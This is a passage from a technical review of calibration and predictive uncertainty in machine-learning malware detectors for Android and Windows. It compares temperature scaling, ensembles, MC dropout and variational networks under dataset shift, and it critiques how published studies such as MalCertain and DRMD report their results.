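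The balanced measures also have drawbacks. If 10% of apps are malicious and a detector gives every app the same probability of being malware, it minimizes ordinary NLL at 0.1 but balanced NLL at 0.5. A detector can therefore improve its balanced score by overstating the risk of malware. Unweighted ECE gives a bin of five apps as much influence as a bin of 5,000, so a few unusual apps can change it considerably.

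The Brier score also shows how much recalibration could achieve. Ovadia and colleagues describe its standard decomposition into three terms. The first depends only on the class proportions. The second, resolution, measures how well the detector separates files into groups with different shares of malware, and the third, reliability, measures miscalibration. In the example,

$$0.0900 - 0.0681 + 0.0045 = 0.0264$$

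If the defender replaced each probability with the true share of malware in its group, the reliability term would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.0219. Most of the score would remain, and reducing it further would require a detector that better separates malicious apps from benign ones.

### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

In its last step, a network converts a number called the logit, $z$, into a probability. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, and a logit of 4.6 gives 0.99. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$:

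$$p_T = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 0.5. With $T=2$, for example, 0.99 becomes 0.91 and 0.30 becomes 0.40. The engineer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on labelled files that the network did not train on. The network's weights stay the same.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this loss is a convex function of $1/T$, so a simple search finds the best value. The exception is when the detector makes no errors on the calibration set. The loss then keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the method makes the detector more confident without limit. This could easily happen with an accurate malware detector and a small calibration set, since a detector with 99.3% accuracy averages less than one error per 100 files. One remedy they give is to require $T \geq 1$.

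They also show that, at the best temperature, the average entropy of the scaled predictions equals their average loss on the calibration files. Temperature scaling thus matches the detector's overall uncertainty to its performance on those files, but it cannot raise the uncertainty for one file while lowering it for another.

This means temperature scaling can't correct some errors. In the example above, 60% of the apps with a predicted probability of 0.30 are malicious, but no positive temperature can move 0.30 above 0.5. Platt scaling, an older method, replaces $z$ with $az+b$, and the constant $b$ can move a probability across 0.5. Temperature scaling is the special case with $a=1/T$ and $b=0$.

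Isotonic regression is even more flexible. It maps old probabilities to new ones with a non-decreasing step function, chosen to minimise the squared error on the calibration files. For the invented detector, it would change 0.01 to 0.011, 0.30 to 0.60 and 0.99 to 1.00. The detector would then label the 50 apps in the middle group malicious, and its total errors would fall from 40 to 30. But this flexibility is risky with small samples, because the method can assign a probability of 1.00, meaning certainty, based on only 60 apps, as it does here.

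### The order of files stays the same

Temperature scaling can't change which of a binary detector's predictions are most uncertain. To prove this, we write the entropy in bits as a function of the logit, $h(z) = H(p)$ with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

1. Changing the sign of $z$ swaps $p$ and $1-p$, which leaves the entropy unchanged. So $h(z)=h(-z)$, and the entropy depends only on $|z|$.
2. The derivative of $h$ is $-z\,p(1-p)/\ln 2$, which is negative for every $z>0$. The entropy therefore falls strictly as $|z|$ grows.
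3. For any $T>0$, $|z_1|/T > |z_2|/T$ exactly when $|z_1| > |z_2|$. Dividing by $T$ therefore leaves the order of the files by entropy unchanged.

Dividing $z$ by $T$ does not change its sign, so every label stays the same. A defender who rejects the 100 most uncertain predictions rejects the same 100 before and after scaling. The errors among the accepted files, the risk-coverage curve and the failure AUROC also stay the same.

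The temperature does change which predictions a fixed threshold rejects. Suppose a defender rejects every prediction with an entropy above 0.4 bits. A file with a probability of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the defender accepts its label. With $T=2$, the entropy rises to 0.44 bits, and the same file goes to an analyst. But a defender who sets the threshold by workload, as Herzog and colleagues do, would raise it to keep the same number of rejections, and the temperature would then have no effect.

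Calibrated probabilities are useful when the defender sets the rejection threshold from the costs of wrong labels and manual checks. If a wrong label costs 20 times as much as an analyst's check, the defender should reject every prediction with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. This rule works only if the detector's probabilities match how often its predictions are actually right or wrong.

The proof requires exactly two classes. A classifier that sorts malware into three families might give one file probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0, and another file 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The first file has the higher entropy, about 1 bit compared with 0.92. With $T=3$, the second file's entropy rises to 1.5 bits while the first file's stays near 1, so their order reverses.

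Even with two classes, there are three exceptions in practice:

- **Numerical ties.** In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, logits of 20 and 40 both produce a probability of exactly 1 and an entropy of 0, so the software has to break the tie arbitrarily. With $T=4$, the logits become 5 and 10, and the tie disappears. Such ties may be common, since Li and colleagues' uncalibrated detectors gave many apps from another source an entropy of zero. Sorting by $|z|$ avoids the problem.
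- **Isotonic regression.** The step function can move the point that maps to 0.5. Suppose it changes 0.30 to 0.60 and 0.55 to 0.90. The file at 0.55 was the more uncertain of the two, but afterwards the file that started at 0.30 is. The function also creates ties, because all files on the same step get the same probability. Platt scaling can move the 0.5 point too, if $b$ is not zero.
- **Scaling members before averaging.** Suppose both members of an ensemble give file A a logit of 1, while they give file B logits of 6 and −0.5. The average probabilities are 0.73 for A and 0.69 for B, so B is more uncertain. If the engineer divides each member's logits by 4 before averaging, the probabilities become 0.56 and 0.64, and A is more uncertain. Scaling the ensemble's average probability instead would keep the original order.

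### Android detectors without dataset shift

Li and colleagues first tested their 24 detectors on files from the same collection as the training data. They split the Drebin collection of 5,560 malicious and 42,333 benign apps into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The ensembles had ten members, and MC dropout and the variational networks made ten predictions per app. The table gives the results for DeepDrebin, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units.

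| Method | Accuracy | Missed malware | NLL | Balanced NLL | ECE | Unweighted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 99.28% | 3.90% | 0.100 | 0.329 | 0.006 | 0.104 |
| Temperature scaling | 99.28% | 3.90% | 0.052 | 0.109 | 0.007 | 0.062 |
| MC dropout | 99.32% | 3.45% | 0.033 | 0.094 | 0.002 | 0.056 |
| Variational network | 98.88% | 3.36% | 0.054 | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.102 |
| Ensemble | 99.37% | 3.99% | 0.063 | 0.211 | 0.005 | 0.160 |
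| Weighted ensemble | 99.36% | 3.99% | 0.058 | 0.190 | 0.004 | 0.095 |

Temperature scaling nearly halved the NLL, from 0.100 to 0.052, and cut the balanced NLL by two thirds. But it would not change which apps a defender rejects at a given coverage, apart from ties, as proved above. NLL is therefore a poor guide to how well a score will work for rejection.

The ensemble had the highest accuracy, but its NLL of 0.063 was worse than that of the single network with temperature scaling. Its uncertainty was not necessarily worse at finding errors, because the ensemble may only have been too confident overall. A temperature could correct that, but Li and colleagues did not test an ensemble with temperature scaling. MC dropout had the lowest NLL, 0.033, and was slightly more accurate than the uncalibrated network, but the difference in missed malware is small. Of the roughly 1,112 malicious apps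 in the test set, MC dropout missed about 38 and the uncalibrated network about 43.

For the other three architectures, one of the two ensembles had the lowest NLL, at 0.046 to 0.049. But for MultimodalNN, which combines five kinds of app features, temperature scaling had the lowest balanced NLL, at 0.086 compared with 0.153 for the weighted ensemble. The weighted ensemble fitted the numerous benign apps better but had a higher loss on malware.

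The measures also give conflicting results for temperature scaling itself, which lowered NLL for all four architectures but slightly raised ECE for three of them. ECE is hard to interpret here because almost all the apps fall into the lowest and highest bins. Before calibration, DeepDroid, which processes sequences of app instructions, had the second-highest ECE after Droidetec, which processes sequences of function calls. But DeepDroid had the lowest unweighted ECE of all four, and its plot of predicted probabilities against observed shares of malware was the closest to the ideal diagonal.

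### Calibration under dataset shift

Temperature scaling matches the detector's average entropy to its average loss on old files. If the detector makes more errors on next year's files, its loss rises, but its entropy may not. The engineer would need labels for the new files to find a better temperature.

Ovadia and colleagues measured the effect in 2019 with images, text and online advertising records. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Temperature scaling gave low calibration errors on undistorted and slightly distorted images, but the errors grew considerably with stronger distortion. Ensembles of ten networks did best overall on photographs, and MC dropout also did better than temperature scaling.

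Ovadia and colleagues' advertising data resembles malware data more closely than photographs do. It contains 37 million records with mostly categorical features, and the task is to predict whether a user clicks. To simulate shift, they replaced feature values at random. Temperature scaling then had a worse Brier score than no calibration. Ensembles did best at most levels of shift, but MC dropout had a better Brier score once the replacement probability exceeded 60%. Variational networks performed poorly on this data, although they had been the best method on shifted images of handwritten digits, so the best method for one kind of data may be a bad choice for another.

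Newer work confirms the weakness of temperature scaling. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images and found that a temperature fitted to clear images barely changed one model's ECE under cloud, from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles only partly reduced the error. Under the heaviest cloud, temperature scaling improved NLL but worsened ECE, so a study that reported only one of these metrics could have concluded that scaling helped or that it hurt, depending on the metric.

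Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner. They found that ensembles were still among the most effective ways to keep probabilities calibrated. Scaling each member before averaging gave lower calibration errors on shifted images, while scaling the average usually gave lower errors on images like the training data. Scaling each member first can also change how files rank by uncertainty, and so which ones a defender rejects, but calibration error does not measure whether the new ranking is better.

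They also found that adding unrelated images to a single network's calibration set improved its calibration under shift but often worsened it on ordinary images. With temperature scaling, the extra images change only the value of $T$. A defender who did the same with a binary malware detector would get probabilities closer to 0.5 but reject the same files at equal coverage.

### Ensembles and larger networks

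Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles do better because they have more weights rather than because their members disagree. They doubled the number of filters in single image networks, and the larger networks were no better than the smaller ones under medium or strong shift.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* by choosing a single network that performed as well as the ensemble. They compared four copies of ResNet18, an image network, with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on a newly collected set. Ensembling and widening the network also tended to improve predictions for the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones. The results are compatible if doubling the filters was not enough to match an ensemble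 of ten.

Abe and colleagues also tested whether disagreement among members adds information about dataset shift. As expected, the members disagreed more on shifted images, but the individual members were also more uncertain about those images. When the members' average uncertainty was the same on ordinary and shifted images, they disagreed nearly equally on both. The extra disagreement therefore came with the rise in the members' own uncertainty and was not a separate signal of unfamiliar data.

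This is a serious objection to using mutual information to distinguish lack of knowledge from noise, since mutual information measures exactly this disagreement. Abe and colleagues advise caution about using it this way. In a case where they could calculate exact Bayesian inference, it did produce the expected extra disagreement, so the problem may lie in how ensembles approximate it. Their experiments used image networks, and they say the results may not apply to ensembles of decision trees, which are common in Windows malware detectors. They still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, because training a single network that performs equally well can be difficult.

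How an ensemble's members are made also matters. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, tested BatchEnsemble, in which members share most of their weights. On a standard set of small photographs, its accuracy, calibration and ability to detect unfamiliar images were close to those of a single network and worse than those of a true ensemble. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the members were almost identical. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) describes a similar problem with members fine-tuned from the same large pre-trained model, which tend to be too alike to help much. With a detector as small as DeepDrebin, an engineer can avoid this problem by training every member from scratch.

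*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) still calls deep ensembles the gold standard, but it also gives some methods that need only one network and one pass top ratings for detecting unfamiliar inputs. These methods measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. Two files with the same logit can lie at different distances, so a distance score can change which files a defender rejects.

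## Does uncertainty rise on Android apps from other sources and later years?

All 24 of Li and colleagues' detectors correctly labeled more than 98% of held-out apps from the Drebin collection. Those apps came from the same source and period as the training data. The researchers then ran two harder tests, one with apps from another source and one with apps from later years. Both tests used the same four architectures and six methods, again with ten ensemble members or ten predictions per app.

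### Apps from another source

In the first test, the detectors were trained on Drebin, whose apps date from before 2013, and then classified apps that VirusShare collected in 2013. Li and colleagues discarded 469 apps that one to three antivirus products flagged, which left 12,383 malicious apps and only 340 benign ones. The table gives the results for DeepDrebin. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malware that a detector finds and the share of benign apps that it labels correctly. Both shares are calculated from the published accuracies and the class sizes.

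| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Malware found | Benign apps labelled correctly | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 63.96% | 77.59% | 63.2% | 92.0% | 5.52 |
| Temperature scaling | 63.96% | 77.59% | 63.2% | 92.0% | 1.65 |
| MC dropout | 74.39% | 83.53% | 73.9% | 93.2% | 1.48 |
| Variational network | 82.69% | 87.07% | 82.4% | 91.7% | 0.64 |
| Ensemble | 61.76% | 78.04% | 60.8% | 95.2% | 3.43 |
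| Weighted ensemble | 59.49% | 76.59% | 58.5% | 94.7% | 3.08 |

The uncalibrated DeepDrebin missed 3.9% of the malware in the Drebin test set but about 37% on VirusShare, or about 4,600 malicious apps. On VirusShare, the ensemble missed about 4,800 and the variational network about 2,200. The variational network raised only one more false alarm than the uncalibrated network, a difference of 0.3 percentage points in the share of benign apps labelled correctly. It had been the least accurate version of DeepDrebin on the original Drebin test, so a defender who chose a method by its accuracy on familiar files would not have picked the one that handled this shift best.

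Li and colleagues suggest that the variational network benefits from regularisation as well as calibration. Its prior keeps weights from taking extreme values that the training data does not support, which can improve the predicted labels as well as the uncertainty estimates.

The advantage did not carry over to every architecture. For MultimodalNN, the variational version had the lowest accuracy of the six, 58.17%, and the ensemble had the highest, 72.66%. MC dropout did best for DeepDroid, at 65.50% compared with 52.85% without calibration. DeepDroid's variational and ensemble versions have identical published accuracies, so one may be a copying error. For Droidetec, the variational version and MC dropout both reached about 65%, up from 60%. Li and colleagues note that variational networks need a suitable prior, which is hard to choose for every architecture.

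NLL is higher when a detector's wrong predictions are more confident. A detector that gave every app a probability of 0.5 would have an NLL of 0.69, or 1 if the logarithm has base 2. Of the 24 detectors, only the variational DeepDrebin had a lower NLL than such a detector would.

### Accuracy against the entropy threshold

Li and colleagues tested whether rejection helps by discarding every app whose predictive entropy exceeded a threshold and calculating the accuracy on the rest. They plotted this accuracy for a range of thresholds. If predictions with lower entropy are more often correct, accuracy should be high at low thresholds and fall as the threshold rises.

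The uncalibrated detectors had nearly flat curves. They gave many VirusShare apps an entropy of zero, and no threshold can reject those. The other methods produced fewer zeros. Ensembles somewhat improved the accuracy of MultimodalNN, DeepDroid and Droidetec, mainly on apps with an entropy below 0.3. With DeepDrebin, MC dropout and the variational network did considerably better than either ensemble.

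These curves are hard to interpret because about 97% of the VirusShare apps are malicious, which makes a "malicious" label almost always right. The next table uses the uncalibrated DeepDrebin's detection and false-alarm rates from this test to show how often each label would be right in two collections.

| Labels | VirusShare, 97% malicious | Same rates with 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 64.0% correct | 89.1% correct |
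| "Malicious" labels | 99.7% correct | 46.7% correct |
| "Benign" labels | 6.4% correct | 95.7% correct |

Suppose an uncertainty score depends only on the detector's label and is higher for "benign" than for "malware". On VirusShare, rejecting the apps labeled benign would raise accuracy from 64% to nearly 100%. In a collection with 10% malware, the same rule would lower it from 89% to 47%. The score would not help identify which benign labels are wrong in either collection.

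Balanced accuracy removes most of this effect, since it gives the 340 benign apps as much total weight as the 12,383 malicious ones. Li and colleagues found that the curves for balanced accuracy followed similar trends, so the gains from the variational network and MC dropout did not come only from the class mix. The exception was temperature scaling with DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN, where accuracy was close to 100% at the strictest thresholds but balanced accuracy did not show the same pattern.

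That starting point of nearly 100% is also misleading because the curves compare methods at equal thresholds rather than equal coverage. A temperature above 1 raises the entropies without changing how the files rank by entropy, so the scaled curve starts with a smaller group of more confident predictions. Plotting accuracy against coverage would have avoided this problem.

Li and colleagues also checked whether entropy misses something that disagreement among members would reveal. For 2,000 randomly chosen VirusShare apps, they compared entropy with the standard deviation of the members' probabilities and with the average KL divergence between each member's probability and the overall average, which equals mutual information. All three were closely related for the ensemble and the variational version of DeepDrebin, so the researchers used entropy alone. Abe and colleagues similarly found,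 on images, that disagreement adds little to the members' own uncertainty.

Li and colleagues plot the entropies for VirusShare but not for the held-out Drebin apps, so there is no baseline for judging how much uncertainty rose. The plots do show that many unfamiliar apps still received very low entropies, especially without calibration.

### Apps from later months

For the second test, Li and colleagues took 12,735 malicious and 116,993 benign apps from AndroZoo, a large repository that draws on several app markets. They trained new detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them separately on each month of 2015 and 2016. About 10% of the apps are malicious, which is close to the reverse of VirusShare's class mix. A detector that labels every app benign would therefore have about 90% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

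Balanced accuracy fell considerably as the apps became newer, and balanced NLL and the balanced Brier score got worse. The researchers attribute this to ordinary changes in Android and its apps. Droidetec was especially inaccurate, perhaps because its limited vocabulary of functions did not cover the wider range used in newer apps.

Ensembles improved the balanced accuracy of DeepDrebin, MultimodalNN and DeepDroid for the first several months, but the improvement then shrank. The variational version of MultimodalNN maintained the highest balanced accuracy, at only about 80%. The ensembles' probabilities stayed better calibrated than those of the uncalibrated detectors, and the variational versions of DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN also had good calibration scores.

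Entropy still carried some information about errors. Accuracy and balanced accuracy dropped sharply as the threshold was loosened to accept more uncertain predictions, most clearly for DeepDroid and Droidetec. A defender who accepted only low-entropy predictions would have had a lower error rate than one who accepted everything.

Of the 24 detectors, 22 became less accurate but remained confident in most predictions, giving most apps low entropy. Only the variational versions of DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN did not give most apps low entropy. Li and colleagues conclude that the other 22 lacked a good calibration method for this kind of shift.

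Higher uncertainty caused a different problem for the variational MultimodalNN, which labelled much of the malware correctly but only with high entropy. Its accuracy on accepted apps was very good because most of them were benign, but its balanced accuracy on them was poor until the threshold approached 0.9 bits, where the probability of the predicted label is about 0.68. A stricter threshold would have rejected many of the correct detections that gave this detector the best balanced accuracy before rejection. Analysts could then have confirmed those detections, but they would have been checking labels that were already correct.

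The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim than these results support. It says that "predictive uncertainty indeed helps achieve reliable malware detection in the presence of dataset shift". The summary of the temporal experiment says that calibrated detectors cannot cope effectively with change over time, although it calls variational networks promising. The introduction takes a middle position and says that uncertainty helps "to some extent". Most of the support for the abstract's claim comes from VirusShare, where two versions of one architecture did well. The temporal test is closer to what a deployed detector faces, since its apps arrive in order and its class mix is more realistic, and the evidence there is weaker. (Both tests leave out deliberate evasion, against which Li and colleagues found uncertainty ineffective.)

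### Correcting uncertain predictions

A defender could also use uncertainty to change labels instead of withholding them. *MalCertain* (Li, Xu and colleagues, ICSE 2024) describes a system that does this for Android apps. This group is separate from Li, Qiu and colleagues.

They first checked whether uncertainty separates the detector's correct predictions from its wrong ones when the test malware comes from different collections than the training malware. They trained DeepDrebin on 5,794 malicious apps from two carefully labelled collections, along with benign apps from AndroZoo. The detector missed 42% of the malware from Drebin and 56% from AMD, while its false alarm rate stayed below 2%. More than half of the apps in AMD are adware, compared with only about 0.06% in MalRadar, the larger of the two training collections.

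The researchers then measured uncertainty with five sets of networks: a deep ensemble, a weighted ensemble, MC dropout, a variational network, and an "epoch ensemble" whose five members trained for 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 passes through the data. Wrong predictions generally had higher uncertainty with all five. The variational network separated correct from wrong predictions most clearly, with zero uncertainty for about 75% of the correct ones and about 10% of the wrong ones. If these shares hold for the Drebin test, a defender who accepted only predictions with zero uncertainty would keep 61% of the apps and cut the error rate from 21% to about 3.5%.

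MalCertain turns this difference into corrections in four steps:

1. The base detector labels an app, and the five sets of networks produce their own probabilities for it.
2. The system calculates nine measures of uncertainty from each set. Three are entropy, KL divergence and standard deviation. The other six are differences between pairs of statistics, such as the highest probability minus the median.
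3. A second classifier, which the researchers call the correction model, uses these measures to predict whether the base detector's label is wrong.
4. If it predicts an error, the system switches the label. A more cautious version switches only from benign to malicious.

The difference between the median and the mean shows why the additional measures might help. Suppose five members give probabilities of 1.00, 0.41, 0.42, 0.43 and 0.44. The mean is 0.54, so the app is classified as malicious, even though four of the five members call it benign. A large gap between the mean and the median identifies such cases.

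The correction model needs examples of the base detector's errors, so Li, Xu and colleagues trained it on labelled apps from Drebin. They ran the final test on about 2,000 malicious apps from AMD and as many benign apps. Because the correction model had learned from extra labelled data, they also trained a larger version of the base detector on that data.

| System | DeepDrebin accuracy | MultimodalNN accuracy |
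|---|---|---|
| Base detector | 71.20% | 75.78% |
| Base detector with the extra training data | 83.68% | 84.66% |
| Best correction, either label | 88.09% | 86.24% |
| Best correction, benign labels only | 89.06% | 86.85% |

The abstract of *MalCertain* reports an accuracy improvement of around 21%. This is a relative figure, averaged over four types of correction model with DeepDrebin as the base. Accuracy rose by 15 percentage points, from 71.2% to 86.2%. Retraining the detector with the extra data gave most of that gain, and the average relative improvement over the retrained detector was only 3%. The reported 49% gain in F1 seems too high, because the published scores give an average gain of about 40%.

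Switching labels is riskier than rejecting them, because it helps only if more than half of the switched labels were wrong. In this test, the best correction model for DeepDrebin flagged 793 apps, of which the base detector had mislabelled 734, or 93%. The detector's other 417 errors, out of 1,151, went unflagged. If a defender had sent the 793 apps to an analyst instead of switching their labels, the error rate on the remaining apps would have been 13%, down from 29%.

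The share of errors among the flagged apps was so high partly because of the test. Half of the test apps were malicious, and the base detector misclassified 29% of all the apps. In the more realistic stream of apps that Herzog and colleagues use, a typical detector is wrong on about 8% of apps, and only about a fifth of its most uncertain predictions are errors. Switching the labels on all of those uncertain predictions would create roughly four new errors for each one it fixed.

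Another limitation is that the method needs labelled apps from the new distribution. It may not need many, as accuracy changed little when Li, Xu and colleagues trained the correction model on 1,132 apps, a tenth of the data. But someone has to label those apps after the shift begins and before the correction model can help. The system also takes 0.0125 seconds per app, 50 times as long as the base detector.

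Li, Xu and colleagues also tested MalCertain on 1,600 evasion attempts. The base detector had mislabelled all of the 800 hardest ones. On these, accuracy after correction ranged from 2% to 94% with MultimodalNN and from 5% to 26% with DeepDrebin, depending on the type of correction model. All these files were malicious, so changing every benign label to malicious would have scored 100%, and the test could not measure false alarms.

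### Learning when to reject

*DRMD*, the reinforcement-learning detector from 2025, makes rejection one of three possible actions, alongside the labels benign and malicious. During training, the detector receives a reward for each action and adjusts its network to raise the expected reward. Errors on malware cost ten times as much as errors on benign apps, because malware makes up about 10% of the data. Newer training apps also count for more. For an app six months newer than the first one, and with no extra charge for rejection, the formulas in *DRMD* give these rewards:

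| True class | Correct label | Wrong label | Rejection that avoids a wrong label | Rejection that replaces a correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | +30 | −30 | +3 | −300 |
| Benign | +3 | −3 | +0.3 | −30 |

These numbers heavily penalise unnecessary rejection, and switching to the other label always scores higher than rejecting. If the first label for a malicious app is wrong, switching gains 30 points and rejecting gains 3. If the label is right, switching loses 30 points and rejecting loses 300. A detector that had learned the best possible labels would therefore never reject. The trained detector did reject apps, probably because it had learned to recognise some of its errors without learning to correct them. When the researchers removed the reward for avoiding a wrong label, it rejected no apps.

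The tests of DRMD used two collections of apps, Transcendent (2014 to 2018) and Hypercube (2021 to 2023), each with two sets of features, Drebin (10,000 features) and Ramda (379). The detectors were trained on the first year of each collection and tested on the following years. The main measure was the area under time (AUT), which is essentially the average monthly F1 score.

In the paper's 16 comparisons with uncertainty-based rejection, DRMD could only choose a label, so these comparisons don't test its learned rejection action. DRMD and the ordinary detectors then each rejected their 50, 100, 200 or 400 most uncertain predictions each month. DRMD did better than the best ordinary detector in 15 of the 16 cases, by 12.6 AUT points on average. It was already 5.2 points ahead without rejection, so part of this advantage came from better labels.

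The learned action appears in 12 other comparisons, in which the ordinary detectors rejected the same average number of apps by uncertainty. DRMD came out ahead in 11, by an average of 18.7 points. This again combines the effect of a better classifier with the effect of a better rejection rule. Comparing the two versions of DRMD with each other comes closer to isolating the rule:

| Apps and features | Learned rejection, no extra charge | Rejection by uncertainty |
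|---|---|---|
| Hypercube, Drebin | 64.6 AUT, 80 rejections a month | 64.3 AUT, 100 rejections a month |
| Hypercube, Ramda | 51.3 AUT, 655 rejections a month | 51.5 AUT, 400 rejections a month |
| Transcendent, Drebin | 60.8 AUT, 237 rejections a month | 61.3 AUT, 200 rejections a month |
| Transcendent, Ramda | 56.1 AUT, 585 rejections a month | 55.0 AUT, 400 rejections a month |

In this comparison, learned rejection has no consistent advantage over a simple uncertainty score. Adding a small penalty for each rejection raised the AUT of learned rejection in three of the four cases. For Hypercube with Drebin features, the AUT reached 67.4 with only 53 rejections a month. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. A practical benefit of learned rejection is that the detector can decide on each app as it arrives instead of waiting until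 the end of the month to rank them.

### Android apps from 2021 to 2024

Herzog and colleagues ran the most recent of these tests using AURORA, their framework for evaluating whether a detector's confidence keeps ranking errors correctly over time. They used an extended version of Hypercube with 224,965 apps. The detectors trained on 67,953 apps from 2021, then classified new apps month by month. Each month, analysts labelled 400 apps, usually the most uncertain ones, and the detectors trained on the new labels. The reported results cover July 2022 to December 2024.

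The comparison includes sixteen scores, four of them conformal. The table shows eight of the others.

| Detector and score | Average F1 | Change in F1 per month, in points | F1 on accepted apps | Failure AUROC, first six months | Failure AUROC, last six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD, probability | 43.5% | −0.93 | 43.6% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| DeepDrebin, probability | 38.5% | −1.23 | 31.1% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
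| Random forest, probability | 37.8% | −0.82 | 24.7% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| HCC, probability | 39.1% | −1.04 | 25.8% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| HCC, comparison with training apps | 39.1% | −1.04 | 43.2% | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| CADE, distance | 38.3% | −0.81 | 42.5% | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Drebin, distance from class boundary | 30.4% | −1.32 | 23.1% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| MalCertain, base detector's probability | 29.7% | −1.33 | 24.7% | 0.67 | 0.64 |

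Every detector became worse at finding malware, despite the monthly updates. Thirteen of the 16 scores also became worse at ranking errors. DRMD started with the best ranking but lost much of its lead. Even over the whole period, the 400 most uncertain apps in a month contained at most 31% of that month's errors, compared with about 12% for a random selection of 400 apps.

MalCertain's gains did not carry over to this test. Its F1 was almost nine points below that of DeepDrebin, the type of detector it was designed to improve. However, their training differed because MalCertain had to set aside a fifth of its labelled apps to train the correction model, so the result does not isolate the effect of correcting labels.

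The choice of uncertainty score made a large difference for HCC, a 2023 detector that learns to place similar apps close together. Its two rows use the same predictions but different scores. The first score is the larger class probability, and its ability to rank errors stayed about the same over time. The second compares each app with its nearest neighbours in the training data, and by the last six months it ranked errors slightly worse than chance.

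Yet the second score gave a much higher F1 on the accepted apps, 43.2% compared with 25.8%. F1 does not count correct benign labels, so rejecting them leaves it unchanged, while rejecting a correct detection lowers it. If a score is high only for apps the detector labels benign, using it to reject apps never removes a correct detection, even if the score is poor at finding errors. The class mix had a similar effect on the VirusShare curves. In both cases, a measure on the accepted apps depends heavily on which of the two labels gets the higher uncertainty scores.

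CADE measures how unfamiliar an app is by its distance from the centre of the nearest class in the detector's internal representation. By this measure, the most familiar apps were more likely than average to be misclassified. Among the 1% of apps closest to a centre, the detector misclassified 16.8%, twice the overall error rate of about 8%. When the defender accepted the closest apps first, the error rate among accepted apps stayed above the overall rate until the defender had accepted about 35% of all apps.

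The number of rejections is indirect evidence of whether uncertainty rose over time. Herzog and colleagues set each month's threshold from the previous six months, so a general rise in uncertainty would push more apps over the threshold than planned. Thirteen of the 16 scores rejected fewer apps than planned, with averages between 8.9% and 11.4% compared with a target of 11.7%.

A falling number of new apps explains much of this shortfall. Suppose 4,000 apps arrived each month in the previous half-year, and the threshold was set to reject 400 of them. If 3,500 arrive each month now and the scores have not changed, the same threshold will reject only 350. Monthly arrivals in the test fell from about 5,600 to 1,700. If that fall was steady, unchanged scores would have produced an average rejection rate of about 10%, in the middle of the observed range. So for most detectors, uncertainty seems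 to have stayed about level from one half-year to the next while F1 declined. Training each month on the most uncertain apps may have helped keep uncertainty level.

None of the sixteen scores comes from a deep ensemble, MC dropout or a variational network. MalCertain includes all three, but its row in the table uses only the base detector's probability. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether the variational network's advantage on apps from 2015 and 2016 holds for newer ones.

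On three older sets of Android apps, F1 fell much less or even rose, and rejecting uncertain predictions improved DeepDrebin's F1 on the accepted apps in every test. But in one case the uncertainty score became less reliable while F1 rose. With 50 new labels a month on one of these sets, drawn from AndroZoo, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month, but its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46.

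## Does uncertainty flag errors and new malware families among Windows programs?

Public collections of Windows programs are large enough to test detectors at very low false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that a detector labels malicious, and the detection rate is the share of malware that it finds. Nguyen and colleagues cite an estimate that benign files on a network outnumber malicious ones by 80 to 1. At that ratio, a detector with a 1% false positive rate raises 0.8 false alarms for every malicious file. Antivirus companies therefore want a rate of at most 0.1%, and preferably 0.001%.

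### EMBER2018 and SOREL-20M

The EMBER2018 collection has 600,000 labelled training files and 200,000 test files, and half of each set is malicious. Every test file first appeared after all the training files, so the test includes some drift. Family labels on the malicious files identify the test files whose families are missing from the training set.

SOREL-20M, from the security company Sophos, has 20 million files. Its validation set has 2.5 million, and its test set has 1,360,622 malicious and 2,834,441 benign files. The dataset uses the same kinds of features as EMBER2018 and comes with five trained copies of two detectors, a neural network and a set of boosted decision trees.

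Nguyen and colleagues compared the average prediction of several models or dropout runs with the expected performance of a single one:

| Collection | Detector | Predictions per file | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER2018 | MalConv with dropout | 16 runs | 90.88% | 91.64% |
| EMBER2018 | Logistic regression with dropout | 16 runs | 94.15% | 94.72% |
| EMBER2018 | Boosted trees | 16 members | 93.88% | 93.98% |
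| SOREL-20M | Neural networks | 5 members | 98.56% | 98.81% |
| SOREL-20M | Boosted trees | 5 members | 85.47% | 86.10% |

Averaging barely changed accuracy, but at false positive rates of up to 0.1%, it raised the area under the detection curve by a median of 11%.

### Errors and unseen families

For all five detectors, most correct predictions had low uncertainty and most errors had higher uncertainty, whether measured by expected entropy or mutual information. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that analysts start with the most uncertain files, because the detector is most likely to have mislabelled those.

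Only 363 of the 200,000 EMBER2018 test files belong to families that are absent from the training set. MalConv and the boosted trees gave most of these files higher uncertainty than most files from known families. Logistic regression's uncertainty mostly did not separate the two groups. The researchers think the model is too simple for its 16 predictions to disagree much.

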